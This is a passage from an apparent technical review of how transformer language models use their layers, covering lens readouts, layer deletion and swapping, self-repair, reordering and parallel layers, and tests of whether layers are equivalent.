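The information is often there much earlier. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models. For each layer, they found the directions in the stream that the translator corrects most strongly and measured their similarity between consecutive layers. The similarity rose, levelled off and fell with depth, so they divided the layers into three phases. The table gives their averages, with the share of positions at which each lens's top prediction matched the model's final prediction.

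| Phase | Share of depth | Trained lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: candidates appear | 20% | 20% rising to 35% | about 1% |
| 2: one candidate pulls ahead | 59% | rising to about 56% | 3–10% |
| 3: the winner becomes directly readable | 21% | still rising | 30–50% |

Deeper models had a longer second phase, while the first and third grew little. The method partly determines the number of phases, because it always places one boundary in each half of the model. But the contrast between the two lenses doesn't depend on where the boundaries are. Through most of the layers, the prediction improves in a format that the model's own readout can't use, and the last fifth or so of the layers convert it to one the readout can use.

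This matters for claims that a model makes its decision at a particular layer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, gave four models 100 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets and used the logit lens to rank the letters A to D at every layer. They defined the decision layer as the one where the average rank of the letter the model finally picks improves most. Some layer must satisfy that definition, so the interesting results are how large the jump is and whether it stays in place. These are the accuracies on CommonsenseQA, where guessing would score 25%:

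| Model | Decision layer | Before it | After it | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

In Qwen, all of the improvement came at the jump, while the other three models kept improving after it. The jump can't be an artefact of averaging, because averaging over questions that changed at different layers would have smoothed it out. The decision layer was the same on nearly every dataset, and fine-tuning hardly moved it in the two models tested. The pattern was much weaker in open-ended mathematics problems.

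One of the paper's variations suggests that the jump at least partly reflects an already chosen answer becoming readable as a letter, rather than the model choosing an answer at that point. On another dataset, QASC, Qwen's accuracy after the decision layer was 70% with letters as labels but 57% with Roman numerals, even though its final accuracy was slightly higher with the numerals (77% against 72%). Changing the labels changes what the model has to write, but it shouldn't much affect how the model chooses among the same four answers.

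Gupta and colleagues have better evidence of a real transition, because it doesn't rely on a lens. They ran Pythia-6.9B on a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", and copied the state at the answer position into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but when they copied it at a late layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". Presumably the later attention sublayers can still fetch the letters from the rest of the prompt after an early copy, but no longer do so after a late one. The tuned lens had shown the valid options rising to the top of the ranking in the first half of the model, before the model chose among them. In three of the four models, the switch came at about the depth the lens predicted. Llama3-8B was the exception, partly because the lens kept ranking "neutral",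 which wasn't one of the options, near the top.

When a model first gathers the options and then chooses between them, its processing looks more like two stages than one long series of similar corrections. But each stage spans many layers, so this doesn't show that any single layer is a stage.

### Harder problems

A layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. If a model solves a problem within a single pass by taking steps that each depend on the one before, longer chains of steps should therefore need more layers. There is no particular reason to expect this if its layers mainly average away noise in a shared estimate.

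The evidence is mixed on whether models use more layers for harder inputs. Belrose and colleagues counted how many layers Pythia 12B needed before its top guess stopped changing. On eleven tasks, this number correlated with how long the model had taken to learn the example in training, with coefficients from 0.16 to 0.66. Csordás and colleagues examined which layers affected later computation, and found that the average depth of those layers didn't increase with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. Hu and colleagues found roughly the same depths for common-sense questions, school mathematics and competition problems, and no greater depth in models trained to reason at length.

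Curth and colleagues suspected that these null results came from loosely defined difficulty and from averaging over many answer tokens. They used short family stories in which each sentence states one relation, and the model must combine 2 to 10 relations to complete a sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with a single word. In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, the right answer began to appear in the logit lens several layers sooner when there were few relations to combine than when there were many. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they were also bad at the task. When the researchers retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on these stories, the models took more layers to reach the answer on harder stories. Training only small additions to the attention weights didn't have that effect on the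 lens readings.

This is the better-controlled test, since the number of steps is known and the answer is one token long. It suggests that some models work through dependent steps across their layers. But it is a single artificial task, and the earlier studies may still be right about how models use their layers on average.

### Readable and used

A lens reads the state at a layer, not the update that layer makes, so layer 20 may not have produced a word that first becomes readable there. Later computation may not depend on that word either. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) defines a quantity as readable if a linear decoder recovers it better than chance, and as causal if editing the state along the decoder's direction changes the answer more than comparable control edits do.

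How well a decoder can recover information from a model's states may not match how much those states affect the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image transformers that count objects. At the middle layers, the count was only weakly decodable from the states at the objects' locations in the image, yet replacing those states changed the model's answer. At the final layers, decoders recovered the count from the same locations with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing the states no longer changed the answer, apparently because the model had already moved the information elsewhere.

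The option that is readable at an intermediate layer may also differ from the model's final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering, and distinguished the option a model would finally choose from the one it was about to mention next. On one task, neither was readable at layer 16. At layer 20, the next mention was readable with 91% accuracy, while accuracy for the final answer was 21% and not reliably above chance. A researcher who took the readable option to be the model's decision would have been wrong most of the time. Lens readings across layers also contain information besides the developing answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether an object was in a picture. They found that the tuned-lens scores for "yes" and "no" across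 the layers retained much information about the scene beyond whether the object was there.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a layer doesn't yet encode something because a method can't read it there. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) could read a model's next sub-goal from around layer 40. It warns that the model may have encoded the sub-goal earlier, since the method was suited to the layers with most of the relevant attention heads. The low logit-lens scores in the first half of Llama and Qwen models call for the same caution.

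### Which properties the lenses support

The lenses provide evidence about two of the four properties that make up iterative refinement. One is steady progress toward the output. In the strict sense, this means that the model's own readout gets closer to the final prediction, which happens from about the middle of Llama 3.1 70B and mostly over the last quarter of the Qwen2.5 models. This progress doesn't always continue to the end. Curth and colleagues found that the last few layers of almost all their models spread probability away from the valid answers again. In Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy on the ten-step stories reached 50% at an intermediate layer and fell to 10% at the output, which they attribute partly to a prompt format that the model wasn't trained on. Progress starts at the first layer in the weaker sense that a trained decoder can extract more and more of the prediction, but a model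 built in stages would show that too.

There is good evidence that neighbouring layers share a format. The best of it comes from the long middle phase that Lombardo and colleagues describe, where the translators of successive layers correct much the same directions. There is little evidence that all layers share one format, since early and middle layers mostly don't write in the format that the readout uses, and only the last part of the model converts to it. Neighbouring layers in the middle are therefore poor candidates for separate parts, while the first and last few layers are better candidates.

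A lens can't establish the other two properties, that updates are small and that layers nearly commute, because it reads states without changing the size of any update or the order of the layers. A prediction could improve smoothly at every layer even if each layer depended on the one immediately before it, in which case moving a single layer would ruin the output.

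## Deleting layers and swapping neighbours

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted each layer of a model in turn and, separately, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. They used four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers, and ran them on a million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. After each change, they measured the KL divergence from the original model's output and how often the altered model's top prediction matched the original's.

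Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions of all eight models. The altered models spread their probability over a great many tokens instead of concentrating it on one wrong answer. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, although the GPT-2 models' predictions mostly stayed the same. The models tolerated both changes well in the layers between. Swaps did less harm than deletions, as expected if neighbouring layers interact little. Results on three standard benchmarks were similar.

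The abstract reports that models keep 72 to 95% of their original top-1 accuracy, and the final version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (NeurIPS 2025), repeats the range. The abstract doesn't specify which layers the range covers, but the range can't hold for the first layer, so it must describe either the less sensitive layers or some kind of average. The experiments measured how often predictions matched the original model's, not how often they were correct. In a passage of 200 tokens, 95% agreement means 10 changed predictions, and 72% means 56.

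These results count against the fixed-order assumption for most layers, at least for moves of one position, but they don't show whether a moved layer keeps doing the same job. Lad and colleagues examined this in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL by comparing the sublayers' outputs before and after a swap. In the earlier middle layers, the output of a feed-forward sublayer moved one place forward was closer to the usual output of the layer it displaced than to its own. In later layers, the moved sublayer's output stayed close to its usual one, which was nearly at right angles to its neighbours' outputs. So an earlier middle layer's output seems to depend heavily on the state it receives, whereas a later layer has a more fixed job. The model tolerates moving either kind, but only the later layers look much like separate parts.

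### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues studied 16 models from five families and proposed that models work in four stages, which would explain why layers at either end are so much more sensitive than those in the middle. Measuring the similarity between the states after different layers also revealed blocks of similar layers, with visible boundaries between them.

The first stage is detokenization, in which the model joins tokens into words and names. In early layers, attention goes mostly to the few tokens just before the current one. One attention head (an attention sublayer contains several, which run in parallel) in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B carries information from the earlier tokens of a word such as "refurbishments" to its last token, but doesn't do this for tokens that don't form a word. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding. That would explain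 why deleting it is so destructive, since every later layer then receives vectors unlike those it received in training. Csordás and colleagues object to part of the evidence, arguing that attention to nearby tokens may decline with depth simply because later layers draw on more of the text.

In the second stage, feature engineering, the model computes what the words mean in context. Lad and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer to decide whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. The classifier was most accurate in the middle layers, so the meaning was available there even though the logit lens, which applies the model's own readout to each layer, still showed no confident prediction.

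The third stage, prediction ensembling, starts around the midpoint, where the logit-lens predictions begin to approach the final output. Lad and colleagues found that "prediction neurons", feed-forward neurons that strongly raise the scores of particular tokens, appear at about the same depth and are most common at around 85% depth. To test whether these neurons work together, they trained classifiers to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Classifiers using groups of neurons did better than those using single neurons, and sometimes better than the model itself. This is weak evidence for ensembling, because a classifier with more inputs will usually do better whether or not the model combines those inputs in the same way.

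In the last stage, called residual sharpening in the preprint and residual calibration in the final version, the model removes leftover features and adjusts its confidence. Neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens become more common than prediction neurons, and the feed-forward updates grow longer. Running late layers twice made the predictions more confident.

Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate and that one layer may take part in several stages. If they are right, a layer's position indicates its stage of processing only roughly. Whether a layer is in the first or last tenth of the model matters much more than whether it is the 20th or the 21st.

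### How much each layer changes the stream

Csordás and colleagues studied larger models, mainly the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, and ran most of their tests on ten school mathematics problems. They first divided the length of each layer's update by the length of the stream it was added to. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers.

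The architecture itself causes some decline in the size of updates relative to the stream. Because of normalization, all sublayers produce outputs of about the same length at the start of training, while the stream grows with depth. If the updates pointed in unrelated directions, the stream's length after l layers would be proportional to √l, and the relative size of the next update to 1/√l. Between layers 40 and 41, that relative size would fall by about 1%, so the stream's growth alone can't explain a sudden drop halfway through the network.

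They also measured the cosine between each layer's update and the stream it is added to. A negative value suggests that the layer is erasing something in the stream, a positive value suggests that it is strengthening something, and a value near zero suggests that it is writing something new. The cosine was near zero for the first layer, mostly positive for the next few, and largely negative for the rest of the first half. It became positive again near the middle. But one number can't describe an update that does several of these things at once. A layer that erases a little and writes a lot of new information at right angles to the stream would look like one that only erases.

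Layers sometimes erase part of what the previous layer has just written. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the updates of neighbouring layers in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, a layer's update tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If the two updates are equally long, the second layer removes a fifth of what the first one wrote. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. The pattern was absent early in training and strengthened later. When the researchers scaled one layer's update, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

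Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) explains this more simply: the next layer's feed-forward sublayer damps everything it reads, including the latest update. Either way, a layer's update is an imperfect record of its contribution, because the next layer may remove part of it. But this can't be the general reason models survive deletions, because Patrawala and colleagues didn't find the opposition in GPT-2, one of the two model families Lad and colleagues tested.

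### What skipping a layer does to the others

If removal is clean, the remaining layers go on working as before. Csordás and colleagues tested this by running a prompt normally, running it again without layer s, and comparing the updates of every later layer l. With h̄_l for the altered stream, the relative change is

‖F_l(h_l) − F_l(h̄_l)‖ / ‖F_l(h_l)‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The result is 0 if layer l writes exactly what it wrote before and 1 if the change is as large as the original update. They took the largest value over all tokens and prompts, so as not to overlook layers that the model needs only occasionally.

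Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B changed the updates made by later layers a good deal, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Each value is the largest change across tokens, so a high value could come from a single unusual token. The low values are more informative because they show that no token's updates changed much.

Yet skipping a late layer changed the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping an early one. The late layers therefore matter for the current prediction but barely depend on one another, so deleting one comes much closer to cleanly removing only that layer's contribution than deleting an early layer does.

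In a second version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a certain token and measured the effect on later tokens. Layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few at the top. The architecture explains a small part of this, because no attention sublayer follows the last layer to carry its update to other tokens. But a layer at the midpoint has 40 layers after it that could carry its results to later tokens, and those layers mostly don't do so.

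A related test on Llama 3.1 8B replaced one token's state with an uninformative average, one layer at a time. In an arithmetic problem, the question's tokens mattered to the answer until about halfway through the model and very little after that. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half adjusts next-word probabilities.

To find direct dependencies, researchers removed one layer's contribution from the input of a later layer without letting the change spread any further. Among the early layers, only certain pairs showed strong effects, including some whose layers were far apart. This looks more like a division of labour than a long series of similar corrections.

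Qwen 3 32B was an exception. Its early layers seemed to make very little use of what other early layers had computed at previous tokens. Then a single layer, at around layer 40, brought together most of the information from earlier in the text. This layer is the best candidate in these experiments for a layer with a distinct function.

### Matching layers by depth

A deeper model might use its extra layers for new kinds of computation, or it might spread the same computation over more steps. To find out which, Csordás and colleagues compared two separately trained models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B (28 layers) and Qwen 2.5 14B (48 layers). For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's state from the smaller model's.

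The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, so a layer halfway through one model matched a layer halfway through the other. Every group of layers in the deeper model had a counterpart in the shallower one. Csordás and colleagues take this to mean that the deeper model is a stretched version of the shallower one.

This is decent evidence against wholly new computation, though it comes from only one pair of models. It doesn't show that the layers all do the same thing, because two models that went through the same strict sequence of stages at the same relative depths would produce the same diagonal pattern. If anything, the result supports inferring a layer's stage from its position, if position is measured as a fraction of total depth rather than by layer number.

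In their December 2025 follow-up, Hu and colleagues tried to measure "effective depth", the point at which a model stops composing new features and starts refining its prediction. One measure is the layer where the cosine between the update and the stream turns from negative to positive. The other two use the logit lens, as described in the previous section. The table gives the results as a share of total depth for four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion.

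| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | KL divergence halves | Top-five overlap passes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 61% | 79% | 86% |
| 7B | 28 | 64% | 93% | 96% |
| 14B | 48 | 58% | 85% | 96% |
| 32B | 64 | 69% | 95% | 97% |

By the cosine measure, effective depth was between 56% and 75% in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and task. Larger models had more layers on each side of the transition, but in roughly the same proportion, which is consistent with the results from the linear maps.

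However, the measures give very different results. The effective depth of the 14B model could be 58% or 96%, so the term needs a definition each time someone uses it. The name is also misleading if it suggests that the remaining layers are ineffective, because Llama's late layers contributed a lot to its predictions.

### Three explanations for a small effect

Deleting a layer may change little for three reasons. Most obviously, the layer may have done little. The other two reasons involve self-repair: another component may take over the deleted layer's job, or components that normally counteract the layer may do so less once it is gone.

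Suppose a layer A and a later component B both affect the score of the correct word. In the second row of the table, B contributes only when A is missing. In the third row, B cancels three quarters of whatever A adds.

| | A adds directly | Loss if A is deleted | Loss if B is deleted | Loss if both are deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A did nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B backed up A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
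| B compensated for A | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

A negative loss is an improvement. An experimenter who deletes only A can't distinguish the first two rows, and will underestimate A in the third.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, gave a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 factual sentences to complete, and found both kinds of self-repair. A sublayer's direct effect is what its output adds to the score of the model's top word when everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is how much that score changes when the experimenter replaces the output with one from a different prompt and lets all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although they had expected it to be at least as large because removing a sublayer might also disrupt later ones.

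In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention sublayer of layer 20 contribute more, which is backup. Several late feed-forward sublayers that had been lowering the top word's score also lowered it less, which is compensation. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score.

This seems to contradict Csordás and colleagues' finding that late layers barely respond when another late layer is missing, but the two groups studied different models and measured different things. Suppose a late layer's update is (10, −1), where the second number is its effect on the top word. If a deletion changes that number to 0, the whole update changes by only about 10%, but it no longer suppresses the top word. A late layer can therefore offset much of a deletion's effect on the top word even though its update barely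 changes overall.

Self-repair also occurs on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from models of several families. In their example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, so the other 0.3 is self-repair. They found that the repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, and the model did better without the head.

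Normalization alone may have produced 30% of this repair. Removing a head tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, so the normalization before the readout scales up everything that remains, even if no other component changes its output.

The best-known example of backup is in the 12-layer GPT-2 small. Given a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives a drink to someone, the model has to supply "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for producing the name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three, and the correct name's lead over the wrong one changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. When they also removed eight known backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

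Gong and colleagues also proved that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in any measurement of one component at a time in the intact model. They therefore delete each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once without them, and measure how much more the deletion matters when the main heads are gone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

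Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that self-repair is a reaction. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. They moved these neurons' signal step by step from its normal value to the value for the opposite answer, instead of deleting the neurons. The later units they examined mostly responded linearly, whereas a backup that switches on when something fails should stay flat for a while and then rise. Of the 81 units, 52 were reliably opposing, meaning that their support for the verdict rose as the main signal weakened. On this view, deletion only releases an opposition that was already present, as in the third row of the table.

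The straight lines are fairly convincing, since lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the results at others. But the evidence comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads in the GPT-2 name circuit, and seven followed the same rule. The disagreement with Gong and colleagues matters in practice because an experimenter can see a standing opposition in the undamaged model but can detect a dormant backup only after a deletion.

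The damage from single deletions doesn't reliably add up, either. *Accordion* (2026) studied a model that runs some of its layers twice, and removed the second-run updates of three layers, first separately and then together. When the three layers were neighbours, removing them together did only 15 to 33% of the summed damage from removing them separately. When they were four layers apart, the figure was 96 to 103%. If neighbours backed each other up, removing them together would do more damage than the sum, so something else must explain the result. Neighbours may partly cancel each other's updates, so that removing one leaves the others correcting something that is no longer there, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

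A small deletion effect in the middle of a model is therefore poor evidence that the layer does nothing. Measuring the layer's direct effect helps but isn't enough, because McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have almost no direct effect but a large total effect, since they act through later layers.

### A layer that seems to matter enormously

The strongest evidence against the view that middle layers are robust comes from *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*. It measures perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss) in SmolLM2-135M, a small model with 30 layers numbered from 0. Altering layer 11 raised perplexity by 63,419%, layer 10 by 9,871% and layer 12 by only 6%, while altering layer 17 lowered it slightly.

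Perplexity exaggerates such differences because it grows exponentially with the loss. The loss increases by about 6.5 for layer 11, 4.6 for layer 10 and 0.06 for layer 12. The gap is still very large, but the comparison uses ten sentences and one model, which the paper lists among its limitations.

A more serious problem is that the paper's "ablation" replaces a layer's weights with the average of its two neighbours' weights instead of deleting the layer. Two layers can each work well while their average doesn't, so the replacement layer may harm performance more than the loss of the original does. Garcia points out more generally that whether a layer appears redundant depends on the test.

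The paper's own figures suggest that weights in neighbouring layers have little in common. It subtracts each layer's weights from the next layer's and finds that successive differences have a correlation of about −0.5. Unrelated weights would give the same value, though the paper interprets it as a wave of compensation running through the model. If every weight varies independently with variance σ², the differences W_(l+1) − W_l and W_(l+2) − W_(l+1) share only the term W_(l+1), with opposite signs. Their covariance is −σ² and the variance of each is 2σ², so their correlation is −1/2.

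The first and last layers each have only one neighbour, so the averaging formula doesn't apply to them, yet the table lists both as redundant, at 0.0%. In the same paper, adding random noise to the last layer's weights raised perplexity from 22.6 to 1,289.

The noise test gives reasonable evidence that layer 11 of this model is exceptionally fragile, but much less evidence for a critical core of four layers. Noise in layer 11 raised perplexity to 4,323, and 200 steps of retraining that layer brought it down only to 176. The same amount of noise in layers 8 and 10 raised it to just under 60, about the same as in layer 1. Small models aren't always this fragile, since Lad and colleagues' smallest GPT-2 model is about the same size and tolerated the deletion of middle layers. Deleting layer 11 would show whether the model needs what that layer contributes or is only disrupted by a damaged version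 of it.

The paper gives little evidence for its brain-part labels. It describes its "cortical core", layers 8 to 11, as the seat of deep reasoning, but it measures only how much perplexity rises and how quickly a layer recovers from noise. Neither measure separates reasoning from grammar, memory or anything else the model does. Damaging layers 1 and 2 also had severe effects, so this "brainstem" differs from the "core" mainly in its position near the input. Evidence for the labels would have to show at least that damaging layers 8 to 11 impairs reasoning more than other abilities, and that damaging layers 1 and 2 doesn't.

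## Reordering, replacing and repeating layers

Lad and colleagues found that most layers tolerate being swapped with a neighbour, but this moves each layer by only one place. Larger rearrangements test the fixed-order assumption more strictly. They can also help determine whether layers that share a format do the same job.

*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) rearranges the layers of two models, Llama2-7B with 32 layers and BERT-Large with 24. It compares the layers to painters on an assembly line, each of whom adds a few strokes to a canvas or passes it on unchanged. Because the painters all understand the same kind of picture, any of them can work from a canvas that is less finished than usual.

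In each experiment, they left the first and last layers alone and changed a stretch of middle layers, widening it step by step until it covered nearly the whole model. They never retrained Llama2, but BERT's benchmarks include a round of fine-tuning, so BERT could partly adapt to each new arrangement. Llama2's score was the median over five benchmarks, scaled so that guessing gives 0 and the intact model gives 1. The table ranks the arrangements from least to most harmful.

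| Rank | Arrangement of the middle layers |
|---|---|
| 1 | All in parallel on the same input, outputs averaged, three passes |
| 2 | Random order (average of ten shuffles) |
| 3 | Reverse order |
| 4 | All in parallel, outputs averaged, one pass |
| 5 | Deletion |
| 6 | Copies of the centre layer in every position |

Random order beat reverse order, probably because a shuffle leaves half of all layer pairs in their original order on average, while a reversal leaves none.

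Both kinds of reordering did less harm than deletion, so the layers still did something useful when their input came from the wrong depth. This is better evidence for a shared format than a lens can give, because the layers themselves had to use the unfamiliar state. But the middle layers don't all seem to do the same job. If they did, replacing them with copies of the centre layer should have worked nearly as well as keeping the originals. Instead, scores quickly fell to chance, far below what the model achieved with those layers missing. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation space but perform different functions in it.

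Mistral-7B, whose design is close to Llama2's, gave very similar results. Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order. Belrose and colleagues had found that skipping any single layer of Pythia-6.9B except the first barely changed its loss, so a model can tolerate losing one layer well but tolerate reordering less well.

### Why copies do more harm than gaps

It may seem odd that a model does better with no layer in a position than with the wrong one. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the stretch contains M layers, every update has length u, any two updates have cosine c, and each layer writes the same update wherever it runs. The final state then differs from the normal one by

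- deletion of all M layers: u√(M + M(M−1)c)
- copies of the centre layer: u√(M(M−1)(1−c))

With nine layers whose updates are at right angles (c = 0), deletion causes an error of 3u and copying causes an error of about 8.5u. The nine original updates point in different directions, so their sum is only three times as long as one of them, while nine copies point in the same direction and add up to nine times the length. If the updates were identical (c = 1), deletion would cause an error of 9u and copying would cause no error.

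For nine layers, copying is better once the cosine exceeds 0.44, and this threshold approaches 0.5 as the number of layers grows. In this simplified picture, the ranking that Sun and colleagues found implies that the middle layers' updates have an average cosine below about 0.5.

The finding that copying one layer is worse than deletion doesn't quite rule out the averaging account that Liu and colleagues favour, in which each layer writes the same correction plus an error of its own. Copies of one layer would repeat its error, so the errors would no longer cancel out. But for copying to do more harm than deletion, the error in each update would have to be larger than the correction. The simpler explanation is that the layers have different functions.

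The measured states fit the calculation. When Sun and colleagues deleted five layers of Llama2-7B, the similarities between states at different depths kept their usual pattern. With copies of the centre layer instead, the states became less similar and their variance jumped in the last two layers. They compare the repeated layer to a painter who keeps adding wheels to the same canvas.

### Running layers side by side

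Sun and colleagues were puzzled that running the middle layers in parallel did more harm than running them in reverse order. Feeding the averaged output back through the same parallel layers helped a great deal, and the best number of passes was roughly proportional to the number of layers. Their explanation is that some layers contribute only after others have acted, just as a painter who adds wheels might wait until there is a car on the canvas.

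The averaging itself may explain both results. If M layers all start from the state h, the average of their outputs is

h + (F_1(h) + … + F_M(h)) / M

so each update shrinks to 1/M of its normal size. Running k passes brings it back to roughly k/M. The best number of passes would therefore grow with M even if no layer depended on any other.

Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, added the parallel updates at full size instead. For two neighbouring layers with updates F and G, this removes only the interaction G′F, which is the change in the second layer's update caused by running the first. It therefore tests dependence more directly than a swap, which replaces G′F with F′G and does no harm if the two terms are similar.

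They tested Llama2-7B, which had a perplexity of 6.2 on their sample of text before any changes.

| Change | Layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 15 to 25 | 9.1 |
| All in parallel | 17 to 27 | 9.3 |
| Neighbouring pairs in parallel | 4 to 29 | 9.1 |

Groups of three layers did worse than pairs. Deleting more than a few consecutive layers raised perplexity significantly. Merging layers by averaging their weights was no better than deleting them.

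Calvo González and colleagues call the effect of shuffling surprisingly small, and it is small for a change that puts about a third of the model in random order, but it isn't negligible. A perplexity of 6.2 means that the model gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 16%, and 9.1 means about 11%. Running layers 4 to 29 in pairs removes 13 interactions and raises the loss by 0.38, or about 0.03 per pair if the increase is spread evenly. Each layer therefore depends only slightly on the one just before it, though the small effects add up. Models with some of their layers paired also ran about 1.2 times as fast and kept 95 to 99% of their accuracy.

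They argue that these results contradict the classical belief in a deep hierarchy of features, and that many layers work at the same level of abstraction. The hierarchy does look much shallower than 32 levels. But layers at the same level could still do different jobs whose order doesn't matter, just as someone laying a table can put out the plates or the glasses first.

### Arithmetic suffers most

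Some tasks depend on layer order more than others. In Llama2-7B, rearranging layers usually did the most harm on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on ARC, a set of science exam questions. It did less harm on HellaSwag and on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to. Running layers in parallel degraded performance gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K. Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning involves steps that must happen in order within a single pass through the layers.

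In one example, the model had to find the total cost of three sets of clothes. With a few middle layers run in parallel, it still set up the right multiplications but got the answers wrong, giving 50.50 for three times 16.50, 70.50 for three times 22.50 and 142 for three times 42. It also added those answers incorrectly, getting 192.50 instead of 263. The intact model gave the correct total, 243.

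Part of the contrast may come from the format of the tests. A GSM8K answer is a long piece of text in which one wrong digit can make the result wrong, whereas on HellaSwag the model only has to rank a few given endings. If rearranging the layers corrupted 2% of tokens at random, a 100-token answer would contain no errors only 13% of the time. Test format can't explain the ARC result, though, because ARC is multiple-choice. The idea of ordered steps also fits Curth and colleagues' finding that some models need more layers when a problem requires more dependent steps.

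### Equivalent by which test?

Researchers compressing a model often look for equivalent layers so that they can remove one. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia argues that "equivalent" has no definite meaning until one specifies a test for it, and compares two such tests.

- Replacement distance: overwrite layer i with a copy of layer j, and measure the average KL divergence of the altered model's output from the original's. Do the same with i and j reversed, and take the larger result.
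- Interchange distance: swap layers i and j, and measure the average KL divergence once.

Two layers with a small replacement distance can do each other's jobs. A small interchange distance shows only that their order hardly matters.

Garcia measured the replacement distance for all 276 pairs of layers in the 24-layer GPT-2-Medium, using 100 prompts of 128 tokens. The distance was below 0.10 for 98 pairs and below 0.05 for 18 of them. Layers 4 and 5 were the closest, at 0.036, and nine of the ten closest pairs were within layers 4 to 8. Every pair that included the first or last layer had a distance above 2.0. Swapping neighbouring layers gave similar distances to replacing them, so the two tests largely agree in this model.

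Two other tests used the closest pair, layers 4 and 5. Deleting layer 5 raised perplexity by 5.1%, while merging the two layers by averaging their weights raised it by 677%, even though either layer can replace the other with little effect. This supports the earlier objection to the averaged weights in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*.

Which layers seem safe to delete also depends on the test. Garcia ranked the layers of two larger models by each distance, deleted three layers according to each ranking, and measured the rise in perplexity on the same text. The table includes a control in which three arbitrarily chosen layers were deleted.

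| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest replacement distance | 0.005 | 0.171 |
| Smallest interchange distance | 0.001 | 0.056 |
| Pairs with replacement distance below 0.10 | 27 of 31 | 0 of 102 |
| Pairs with interchange distance below 0.10 | 31 of 31 | 18 of 102 |
| Perplexity rise, layers chosen by replacement | 39% | 48% |
| Perplexity rise, layers chosen by interchange | 40% | 10% |
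| Perplexity rise, random control | 40% | 17% |

In Qwen3-8B, many layers could swap places, but none could replace another well. Deleting layers chosen by replacement distance did much more damage than deleting layers chosen at random. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two rankings gave entirely different sets of three layers to delete (9 to 11 and 24 to 26). Deleting either set did equal damage, and neither ranking was noticeably better than the control. Both rankings were better than random choice for deleting one or five layers.

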